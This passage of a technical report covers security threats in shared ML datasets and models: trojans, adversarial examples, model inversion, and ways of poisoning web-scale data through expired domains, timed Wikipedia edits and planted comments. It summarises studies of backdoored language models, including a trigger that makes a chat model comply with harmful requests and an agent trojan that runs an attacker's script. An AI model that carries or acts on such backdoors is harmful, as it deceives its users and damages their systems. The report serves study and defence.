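# Security of shared datasets and models: adversarial examples, trojans and model inversion

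## Shared datasets, shared models and the attacks they allow

A machine-learning system is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Few organisations build one from nothing. A developer typically downloads a public dataset, or a model already trained on one, trains that model further on a smaller set of examples, and uses the result. Sometimes several organisations carry out the last round of training together. Sharing data and models saves a lot of money and labour, but it makes the developer dependent on strangers. A dishonest supplier can plant hidden behaviour in a dataset or a model. Someone who downloads the finished model can use it to design inputs that make it fail, or to recover private information about the people whose records were used to train it.

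### How a model is made

A model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it. Those numbers are its weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training is the procedure that sets them. The training program runs an example through the formula, compares the output with the right answer and computes the loss, a single number for how wrong the output was. It then works out the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Last, it shifts all the weights a small step against the gradient and goes on to the next examples. With w for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step:

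w ← w − η ∇L(w)

After enough training steps, the weights give a low loss on the training data. No one chooses the weights individually, and no one can tell from them how the model will behave on an untested input. Many of the security problems with shared models stem from this.

The early layers of a trained image model, called the encoder, convert a picture into a list of numbers, called features, that represent things like edges, textures and shapes. The last layer produces an answer from the features. An encoder trained for one task is often useful for another, so a developer can keep it and replace or retrain the rest of the model. This reuse is called transfer learning. The original model is called a pretrained model, and training it further on data for the new task is called fine-tuning. Whoever made the shared dataset or model is described as upstream of the developers who build on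 it, who are downstream.

Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories observe in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that collecting and labelling enough data is too expensive for most organisations, so they fall back on public or commercial datasets. When data is too sensitive to publish, organisations can use federated learning, in which each participant keeps its own data and sends only model updates to a server.

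### How much developers share, and how flaws spread

Hugging Face, a company that lets anyone publish and download models and datasets, hosts the largest public collection of models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million of them. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün counted 3,273,389 public model repositories there while searching for malicious files, as reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). Düzgün is a tool maker who published the count on his own blog, but it is consistent with the company's own figures. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models, over 500,000 public datasets and 13 million users for 2025.

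The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) relays a company finding that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. If this second-hand figure is right, an attacker would gain little by publishing another obscure model and much more by tampering with a popular one or imitating it. The concentration also helps defenders somewhat, since 1.5% of three million is about 45,000 repositories, which is a feasible number to check.

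Downloads understate the reach of a popular model, however, because other models are derived from it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if its maker took another model's weights and then trained them, stored them at lower precision to save memory (quantizing), or combined them with the weights of other models (merging). Using the same architecture or code does not count. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot with about 3.02 million recorded links of this general kind.

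Researchers usually picture these families as trees. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) the root is a pretrained model that nobody has fine-tuned, and every other model m has exactly one parent, pa(m), whose weights are its starting point. Slightly simplified, with FT for fine-tuning and D for the new data:

w(m) = FT(w(pa(m)), D(m))

The formula shows why a child model might inherit a flaw, because its training starts from the parent's weights. Real model families are more complicated. A merged model has two or more parents, and the definition assumes that every intermediate generation is on record, which a public hub cannot guarantee.

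One family that Laufer and colleagues mapped had 147 models over five generations, beginning with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. Eighteen models were derived directly from IBM's base model, thirteen of them quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen were used to make further models, and most of the family descended from those two. A problem in either would have reached far more models than a problem in any of the other sixteen, and IBM did not necessarily make either one.

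Derived models tend to be less well documented than the models they come from. Each repository can have a model card, a page that describes what the model is for and how its makers trained it. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of all models. Where a parent model and a model derived from it both had cards, the parent's was about twice as long on average. About 30% of derived models had cards with wording that marks automatically generated text. Someone who downloads a fourth-generation model is likely to learn less about it than someone who downloads its ancestor, even though the later model has been modified more times.

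Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, offer the most direct current evidence on how vulnerable models spread. They studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as of January 2026. They found references to 3,757 of these models (22.1%) in 5,040 repositories on GitHub, a site where developers share software. None of the recurring usage patterns they extracted from this code included a check on where a model had come from. Only 136 of the flagged models had fine-tuned versions. These 419 versions had 22,963 downloads in total, and the database had flagged 43 of them too.

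This is good evidence of exposure but weak evidence that child models inherit problems from their parents. The flags cover files that can run code when loaded, malicious changes to a model's architecture, and unsafe operations at run time. A child may be flagged simply because its maker saved it in the same risky file format. One widely used sentiment classifier in the study had 24 children, of which only four had moved to a safer format. Most of the 24 had never been scanned, so the true number of affected children could well be above 43. A flag also does not prove malice, since the flagged model that appeared most often in code is one that Hugging Face made to test its own software. Experiments are needed to determine whether hidden behaviour in the weights themselves passes from parent to child, because a survey of this sort cannot settle it.

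### Lohn's three shared resources

In *Poison in the Well*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2021) warned about the datasets, pretrained models and software libraries that machine-learning developers share. He based his argument on earlier security failures in shared software. In 2014 a single flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption tool maintained by a handful of volunteers, left at least 44 of the 100 most popular websites open to data theft. Attackers had since taken over popular code libraries or uploaded malicious ones under names that differed from the real ones by a typo. Lohn thought that machine-learning developers relied on shared resources at least as heavily as other software developers did, and checked them less.

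Two of his examples show how deep the dependence already was. In 2016 Google's engineers found that neural networks let them cut the code of its translation service from 500,000 lines to 500. The work had moved into training data, trained models and TensorFlow, a library of 2.5 million lines. Most developers who needed labelled photographs started with ImageNet, a set of more than 14 million images sorted by hand into over 20,000 categories, because hardly anyone could afford to make another.

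For datasets, Lohn worried about small alterations, including some that a person would not notice and some that left every label correct. He thought pretrained models were harder to check, because a publisher may withhold the training data or provide a clean dataset after training on a corrupted one. Libraries have ordinary software bugs, and a bug in one library affects every library that uses it. In 2019, researchers found a flaw with a severity of 9.8 out of 10 in NumPy, a numerical library that most major machine-learning frameworks rely on.

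Lohn conceded that it was difficult to say how serious the risks were. His examples of poisoned datasets and models came from laboratories, and the real attacks he cited were on conventional software. The main change since then has been the amount of sharing. In 2021 he directed readers looking for pretrained models to GitHub, ModelZoo and developers' personal pages. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index for more than 5 million AI-related projects on GitHub in late 2025, up from a million in 2020. His scheme also describes datasets and models that one party finishes before another obtains them. It fits joint training less well, because the participants build the shared model together and each can affect it in every round.

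### Trojans, adversarial examples and model inversion

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, intended to give people in different fields a shared vocabulary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes it as AI 100-2 E2025. It sorts attacks by when the attacker acts, what they can control, how much they know and which property of the system (integrity, availability or privacy) they want to break. Integrity fails when the system gives the attacker's preferred answers instead of correct ones. Availability fails when other users can no longer get timely and reliable service, for instance because someone has corrupted so much training data that the model is useless. Privacy fails when restricted information about the training data or the model leaks out.

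The main distinction in what attackers know about a model is between white-box access, which includes the model's weights, and black-box access, which allows only queries and their answers. Some forms of access fall between the two. Publishing a model for download gives white-box access to anyone who downloads it.

| Attack | When the attacker acts | What the attacker needs | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
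| Trojan | Before or during training, and again in use | Control of some training data or of the weights, and a way to get the trigger into an input | Integrity |
| Adversarial example | In use | Control of an input, together with the weights, a similar model or many queries | Integrity |
| Model inversion | After training | The weights, or many queries | Privacy |

A trojan, called a "backdoor" in many papers, is hidden behaviour in a model's weights that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, because otherwise the model's ordinary performance would suffer and its users would become suspicious. This rarity also makes a trojan hard to find, because the model behaves normally when tested on ordinary inputs. When the trojan comes from poisoned data, the attacker needs access to both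 the training data and, later, the model's inputs. Vassilev and colleagues know of no other class of attack in the literature that requires both.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to see, so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the model or its training data. The method uses gradients, as training does, but changes the input's pixels to raise the loss instead of changing the model's weights to lower it. Calculating the gradient directly requires the weights. An attacker without them can work on a surrogate, a similar model that they do have, or probe the target with repeated queries.

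Model inversion uses a model to reconstruct features of its training data. In a common form, the attacker again holds the weights fixed, starts from a blank or random picture and adjusts it until the model is highly confident that it belongs to a chosen class. Vassilev and colleagues categorise this as data reconstruction and note that the result is a representative of the class, which resembles the training images but is not one of them. The privacy risk depends on what the class represents. In a face-recognition model, each class is a person, so the representative is a likeness of that person, and Smith and Ingram report that attackers can obtain recognisable images this way. In a model that sorts scans into healthy and diseased, a representative may be no more than a typical diseased scan. Training-data extraction is a different attack, which recovers individual records exactly or almost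 exactly. Membership inference aims to determine only whether a given record was in the training set.

A model file can also carry malware, which is a separate threat. Malware is ordinary malicious code that may run when somebody opens the file, whatever the weights contain. Vassilev and colleagues mostly leave conventional cyberattacks to existing security taxonomies.

How often these attacks happen outside laboratories is disputed. Smith and Ingram warn that academic attacks often ignore operating conditions and may fail in practice, and that an attacker who has already broken into a system can usually do harm by simpler means. Their argument is persuasive for a model on a company's own servers, but less so for one on a public hub, where an attacker can study the weights or offer altered ones without breaking in.

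### Three hospitals and four attackers

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the attacks. Suppose three hospitals want software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, but none has enough labelled scans alone. They download an image encoder that a university laboratory pretrained on a public dataset of web images and shared on a model hub. The hospitals fine-tune it jointly on their scans, exchanging only weight updates because none may let its scans leave the building. When the model works well enough, they publish it for smaller clinics to use.

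Four kinds of people could attack this model by means peculiar to machine learning. (Whoever writes code for a shared library could do harm as well, mostly in ways familiar from ordinary software.)

A data contributor is anyone whose material ends up in a dataset. Here it might be the owner of a website from which the laboratory took pictures, or a person who labelled them. A contributor who turns attacker controls only a small part of the training data and often can't choose the labels. They never handle the model's weights and probably don't know about the hospitals, but they can still try to plant a trojan or reduce the model's accuracy.

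The model publisher is the laboratory that uploaded the encoder, or an impostor who has stolen its account or chosen a similar name. This attacker sets every weight and can keep training until a trojan works reliably and the model still scores normally on standard tests. It is unclear how much of the attack survives the hospitals' fine-tuning, though some trojans do, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The attacker must also get the trigger into an X-ray at a clinic, which may require an accomplice.

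A training participant is one of the hospitals, or somebody who has broken into its computers. The participant affects the shared model through the updates it sends. It also receives the model as training proceeds, so it can look for traces of the other hospitals' patients. The other two may be unable to see the data it trained on.

Anyone can download and use the finished model, including clinics. Users cannot change the copies that other clinics run, but they can alter a scan so that the model misreads it, perhaps to support a false insurance claim. They can also try inversion and membership inference against the patients whose scans the hospitals used. If the hospitals had kept the weights and answered queries over the internet, they could have limited the number of queries and noticed odd ones. Because the weights are on a public hub, users can make as many attempts as they like on their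 own computers, and the hospitals have no record of them.

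## How an attacker gets data into a shared dataset

In the hospital example, the university laboratory trained its encoder on pictures from the web, and one possible attacker was the owner of a website that supplied some of them. Most research on data poisoning assumes that the attacker has already got something into the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how a stranger with little money and no inside knowledge could do it. They found two routes, and which one an attacker can use depends on how the maintainers publish the dataset.

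### Lists of addresses and snapshots

Some datasets are lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, one of the largest public image datasets, pairs more than five billion image addresses with captions. LAION (2023), the non-profit that maintains it, offers only the links. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies raises copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who wants the dataset runs a program that visits every address and saves what it finds. Two people who do this a year apart can get different images for the same captions.

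Other datasets are snapshots. The maintainer copies the content at a particular time and gives everyone the same copy. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of itself, and an organisation called Common Crawl regularly publishes snapshots of a large part of the public web. Nobody can alter a snapshot once people have downloaded it, but the snapshot preserves any malicious text that was on a page when it was copied.

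An attacker can tamper with a list at any time after its publication. With a snapshot, the attacker has to change the page before the copying program reaches it and keep the change in place until then.

### Buying expired domains

Carlini and colleagues call their attack on lists of image addresses split-view poisoning, because the maintainer saw one picture at an address and later users get another. The attack is possible because a domain name's holder must pay a recurring fee to keep it, and anyone can register the name once the payments stop.

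The list is public, so the attacker can check which of its domains have lapsed, rank them by the number of images each would provide per dollar, and buy the best ones. The attacker's server then answers every request for those images and can return any picture. The attacker can't change the captions, which are part of the list, but can choose domains whose captions already mention the right subject. The attacker doesn't need to know who will download the dataset or when.

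In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images, for $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker with $1,000 could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they studied. A table in the same paper gives somewhat lower minimums, from 0.01% to 0.61%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Old lists are the most exposed. Expired domains accounted for 6.48% of the images in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, against 0.29% in the English part of LAION-5B, from 2022. Even a new list is vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M, a set of 747 million images, was released, $1,000 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of it. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it, and some of the domains collected first had already lapsed.

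The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains, so the researchers measured how often this happened. For each dataset, they bought six expired domains, returned an error message to every visitor and logged the requests. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, and if those images made up at least half of that IP address's requests to the domains. By this strict rule, they recorded more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. People rarely downloaded the billion-image lists whole and instead used smaller datasets drawn from them, which contain the same image URLs.

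### Content hashes

The matching defence is a content hash, a short code that a program computes from a file and that changes if any part of the file changes. The maintainer computes the hash H(x) of each image x at the time of collection and publishes it next to the address. A later user's program receives some image x′ and keeps it only if

H(x′) = H(x)

If the hash function is secure, an attacker cannot practically make a different image that passes the check. The check therefore stops split-view poisoning, as long as the maintainer hashed the image before the attacker replaced it.

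Checking images against their original hashes also rejects many good ones, because websites constantly resize, crop and re-encode their pictures. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would have rejected 62% of the images still online, although the researchers found no trace of the attack in that dataset. A perceptual hash, which gives similar pictures the same code, would reject fewer, but it offers little protection because an attacker can design a poisoned picture that has the same code as the original.

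A hash check also can't detect a file that people and programs read differently, because nobody has changed the file. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) examines PDF files in which the text on the page differs from the text that software extracts for a language model. Many PDF-reading programs and language-model services were vulnerable, and the defences in the study only partly deterred the attacks.

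Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem. Six of the datasets now include image hashes: Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged, but users have to switch it on. According to an April 2025 copy of the program's instructions on ecosyste.ms' *img2dataset* page, the check is an option for people who want to be "extra safe", and some of the images it rejects are still good.

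Publishing hashes achieves little if nobody checks them. The face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one could verify them. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so reveals no new weakness. Carlini and colleagues replied that the checks were missing from every large dataset of the previous decade, and that LAION-400M's maintainers had made the hashes optional because many users would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. The reply is convincing, but it also suggests that warning maintainers will not be enough while users who check the hashes lose so much of their data.

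LAION (2024) says it computed the hashes for LAION-5B in March 2023 in response to the study. But the dataset draws on web pages that Common Crawl gathered up to September 2022. If LAION hashed a fresh download rather than files saved at collection, any picture that an attacker had swapped in before March 2023 would pass the hash check.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found links in it to suspected images of child sexual abuse, and reissued it the following August as Re-LAION-5B. To clean it up, LAION compared the dataset's hashes with child-protection organisations' hashes of known illegal images and removed 2,236 links without having to open any.

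LAION also says that the hashes keep unknown images out of the new version, but they do so only for users who run the check. The address lists are still in use. In mid-2026 Hugging Face showed 4,269 downloads in a month for one part of Re-LAION-5B. In August 2026 img2dataset's page on PyPI, a public index of software packages, still listed LAION-400M among its examples. Neither page shows how many users verify what they download.

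### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia does not allow programs to copy its live site and publishes regular snapshots for them to use instead. Anyone can edit an article, but editors undo about half of all malicious changes within five minutes, so a change made at a random time will probably miss the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues describe an attack they call frontrunning, in which the attacker edits an article shortly before the snapshot program copies it. The snapshot then keeps the change even if an editor soon undoes it on the live site.

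The timing was easy to predict in 2022. Snapshots of the English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several copying programs ran side by side, each working through its own block of articles in numerical order at a steady speed. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published the starting time. Writing t₀ for the start of the snapshot and tᵢ for the moment when the program copies article i, the prediction is

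tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

where "prev" marks the previous snapshot. Wikimedia did not publish the copying time of each article, but the public edit history shows which edits made it into the last snapshot and which came too late, and that narrows the time down. Most predictions were right to within about half an hour.

A malicious edit fails if it is made after the article is copied into the snapshot, or so early that somebody undoes it before then. The researchers combined their prediction errors with 18 months of data on how quickly editors undid changes. About 32% of reversals took longer than an hour. With the best timing, an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot.

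The researchers calculated this figure without editing any articles. The calculation ignores rate limits on editing and bans on offending accounts, which would stop anyone who tried to change that many articles. It also allows only one attempt per article, though a determined attacker could make several. The figure suggests that an attacker could succeed with a few chosen articles, but it is not a reliable forecast for the whole encyclopedia. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing of the copying is easier to predict.

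Wikimedia could defend against this by copying the articles in random order. An attacker would then have to keep a malicious edit in place for the whole period. If editors need 2.5 hours on average to notice it and the copying takes 24, the protected share is

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Both figures come from past editing data, not a trial. Both defences depend on somebody noticing the edit, so they would work less well on articles that few people watch, in languages with few editors, and against subtle changes that look like ordinary corrections. The first defence also weakens if the attacker uses many accounts to restore the edit. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged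 the problem before the paper came out, but the paper records no change to the snapshots.

The effect on a language model depends on how much of its training data comes from Wikipedia. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) calculated that an attacker could use this method to poison up to 0.27% of the training data for OLMo, a language model whose makers publish their data. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of that data.

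### Planting text in public comments

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) points out that Wikipedia is a small target because it supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer dataset for training OLMo models. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl. The paper therefore studies a route that covers a much wider range of websites, in which the attacker posts text in comment sections on other people's pages.

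A comment has to get through three stages before it reaches a training set. The page must accept comments, the program that extracts plain text from the page must keep the comment, and the document must pass the filters that developers use to remove poor text. Graf and colleagues multiply the chances:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Each chance after the first applies only to pages that passed the previous stage. To estimate the first, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and detected comment sections on 3.4%. Text extraction then kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The last chance combines three filters: 28.8% of documents passed basic rules on things like length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed a test for English, and 47.1% of those passed a quality test.

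The result is about 0.13%, though the paper's introduction once gives 0.15%. Other researchers have found that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a trojan in a language model. At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages for 250 documents to survive.

That number could be too high or too low. It applies to an attacker who picks pages at random, and most pages have no comment section. An attacker who posts only where comments are possible would need about 6,300 comments at the same rates. But in a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% of pages with comments (84,429 of 372,883) took posts without an account. If only those pages count as injectable, the overall chance falls to about 0.03%, and the attacker needs around 820,000 random pages.

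The researchers simulated the injection to avoid harming real websites. They replaced existing comments with their own text in saved copies of pages, and tested posting only on websites they had set up themselves. The study therefore gives good evidence about what happens to a comment once it is on a page, at least under Dolma 3's filters, which may differ from those of commercial developers. It gives much weaker evidence about whether the comment would get past spam filters and moderators and still be there when the crawler arrived.

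Advertisements failed as a way to get text into a shared dataset. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's copies of pages and found no text advertisements. Nearly all the slots were empty, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code. When they opened 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames whose text the extraction program cannot read.

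Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it, which gives partial protection. In one test, false claims in ordinary prose survived the rewriting in 65.3% of documents, while a trojan's trigger survived in 6.7% and random characters in 1.2%.

Neither hashes nor snapshot timing would stop this attack, because there is no earlier, trusted copy of the page to compare with, and a comment that nobody deletes will still be there when the crawler arrives. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments when they extract text, give less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, or compare successive copies of a page and treat newly added comments with suspicion. Website owners could require commenters to have accounts. WordPress, a program for running websites, was present on 85.2% of the pages with comments, so changing its default settings could have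 a large effect. The researchers tested none of these measures. Removing comments looks the most direct, though developers would lose the useful ones too.

### Poisoning outside research

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used split-view poisoning. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands since publication and now returned different pictures. They found one in Conceptual Captions 3M, where the new owner was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of its 4.2 million domains with altered images. The search ended in August 2022, so it doesn't cover later years. Searching for planted comments would be harder, because a comment leaves no record of a change of ownership.

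*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real case of data poisoning. Microsoft shut Tay down after 16 hours online because hostile users had led it to post offensive messages. However, those users reached Tay by talking to it, not through a shared dataset. The paper also warns that organised groups already publish large amounts of false material and that language models may train on it. This is a plausible risk, but not a documented attack on a dataset.

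Researchers who train models on web data seldom discuss the possibility that it has been poisoned. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of security research on language models, found three papers that trained models on possibly poisoned internet data and 17 more that probably did. None of the 20 mentioned the risk.

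## What poisoned data does to the models trained on it

An attacker can plant pictures or text in a shared dataset, for instance by buying expired domains or posting comments, but does not control the model, the rest of the data or the order in which the data is used in training. The attacker depends on ordinary training to turn a few planted examples into the behaviour they want. This often works in laboratory experiments, but it is much less certain how much of that behaviour survives the later training used to make a finished product.

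### How training produces a trojan

Suppose an attacker stamps a small pattern on some photographs of dogs, labels them "fish" and slips them into a dataset. The training program can't tell these examples from the others. If they make up a share ε of the data, the loss that the program tries to reduce is

L(w) = (1 − ε) L_clean(w) + ε L_poison(w)

Learning to tell dogs from fish lowers the loss on clean photographs, and learning that the pattern means "fish" lowers the loss on poisoned ones. The two hardly conflict, because weights that respond only to the pattern have no effect on clean photographs, where it doesn't occur. Training on clean photographs therefore doesn't undo the rule, and a large network has plenty of spare weights to store it. The poisoned photographs may show different breeds and backgrounds, but they all carry the pattern, so training on each of them strengthens its link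 to "fish". A pattern that was common in correctly labelled photographs would make a poor trigger, because training on those photographs would weaken the link.

A language model acquires a trojan in much the same way. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge amount of text. If gibberish always follows a certain phrase in that text, gibberish is the correct prediction after the phrase, and the model learns this as it would any other pattern.

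Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, use three measures for a trojan that makes a model switch from English to German. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that make the model switch. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model continues in English. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs containing a phrase similar to the trigger. An attacker wants all three to be close to 100%. If near-trigger accuracy is low, the trojan activates by accident, and users may notice and report it.

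An image classifier's clean accuracy is usually its score on an ordinary test set, so a good score doesn't rule out a trojan.

### Poison with correct labels

A person checking the labels would notice a dog labelled "fish". Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker could poison a model without false labels if the developer reused a public encoder. Their attack, called feature collision, makes the model misclassify a single picture that the attacker chose in advance. The attacker doesn't have to alter that picture, so there is no trigger, and the result is not a trojan in the usual sense.

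The attacker starts with the target picture t, say a fish, and a base picture b, say a dog. Writing f for the encoder, the attacker searches for a poison picture p:

p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β ‖x − b‖²

The first term is small when the encoder gives x nearly the same features as the target fish. The second is small when x still looks like the base dog, and β sets its weight. The solution is a picture that any honest labeller would call a dog but that the encoder places among the fish. The developer then trains a new last layer on the features. To put the poison on the "dog" side, training has to shift the boundary between the two classes, which also puts the target fish on that side because its features are almost the same.

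Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a widely used image model of the time. They froze the encoder and retrained only the last layer, using 900 images of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned image. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different target, and the attack succeeded every time. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 points from 99.5%, too little to alert anyone. An earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

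The perfect score is partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 trainable weights and was trained on only 1,801 pictures, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100% isn't generally possible.

Retraining every layer made the attack much harder. In a test with a smaller network, the decision boundary hardly moved. Instead, the early layers changed until the poisoned frog image had the features of a frog again and was no longer close to the target aeroplane in feature space. The researchers then used about 50 poisons and blended a faint copy of the target into each, which raised the success rate to as much as 60%.

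Feature collision also requires knowledge of the encoder. This is easy to get when the encoder is on a public hub, which is one of the less obvious risks of sharing models. If the three hospitals in the earlier example froze the laboratory's encoder and trained only a last layer, an attacker who could add one correctly labelled scan could compute f exactly. For encoders the attacker doesn't have, *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes attacks that use several surrogate encoders at once. Different encoders produce features of different lengths and sizes, so the method rescales the distances to stop one encoder from dominating the search.

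### How many documents a trojan needs

In 2025, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and several research institutions found that the success of a poisoning attack on a language model depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had generally described poison as a percentage, which reassured developers of large models because even 0.1% of an enormous dataset is a lot of text for an attacker to supply.

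Researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. For each of these eight configurations, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data, and they ran every combination three times, producing 72 models. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

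To measure success, the researchers compared the perplexity of the text the models produced with and without the trigger. Perplexity is a number for how unpredictable a text is, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a working trojan. With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, the arithmetic is

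250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

For the 600-million-weight model, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the data. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did almost nothing to protect it. One possible reason, based on the mixture formula, is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it supplies hardly any examples that would counteract the trojan's effect on the weights. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

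A second set of experiments, with the trojan that switches from English to German, used Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion weights. The researchers resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. However, the model needed more of them in total when many fell into the same batch, the group of examples processed before each adjustment of the weights. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn a trojan, but they did not test this.

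The same pattern appeared with poisoned fine-tuning data. This trojan made the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The model still behaved normally without the trigger, and its scores on standard tests hardly changed. This attack would be harder for an outsider to carry out, because fine-tuning data seldom comes straight from the public web.

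These results show that a fixed number of documents can plant a simple trojan during pretraining, but not that the trojan will still be there when the model is released to the public. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and language switching partly because both can be measured straight after pretraining, whereas more useful attacks usually show up only after further training. When they continued training Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had only three cases to compare and drew no rule. They did not put any of their poisoned models through realistic post-training, the later stages in which a developer turns a text predictor into an assistant. By their account, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* had already found that gibberish trojans could survive two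 such stages in models of up to 7 billion weights.

The figure of 250 poisoned documents may also be too low for comments on web pages, because comments are short. The estimate that an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages combined this figure with the survival rate estimated by Graf and colleagues. But their comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain fewer than 10,000 words, compared with 420,000 tokens in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker could have to try many times more pages.

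### Trojans that survive post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tracked the effects of poisoned data from pretraining to a finished command-line agent, a language model whose output a computer runs as commands. The trojan made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so the same trojan can do different kinds of damage later.

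The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights and were trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They were then trained on clean data in three stages: first imitating good answers, then learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practising command-line tasks that a program could mark.

The study compared two kinds of trigger. A rare-string trigger is a sequence of characters that hardly ever occurs in normal text, so the attacker must place it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. An ordinary-string trigger appears in the victim's normal work. Hu and colleagues used file paths containing a particular company's name, so users on that company's computers would type the trigger themselves.

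An attack on a test prompt counted as successful if the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. The reason given is that a real agent would meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The table gives the average over three training runs, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Model size (weights) | Ordinary-string trigger | Rare-string trigger |
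|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) |
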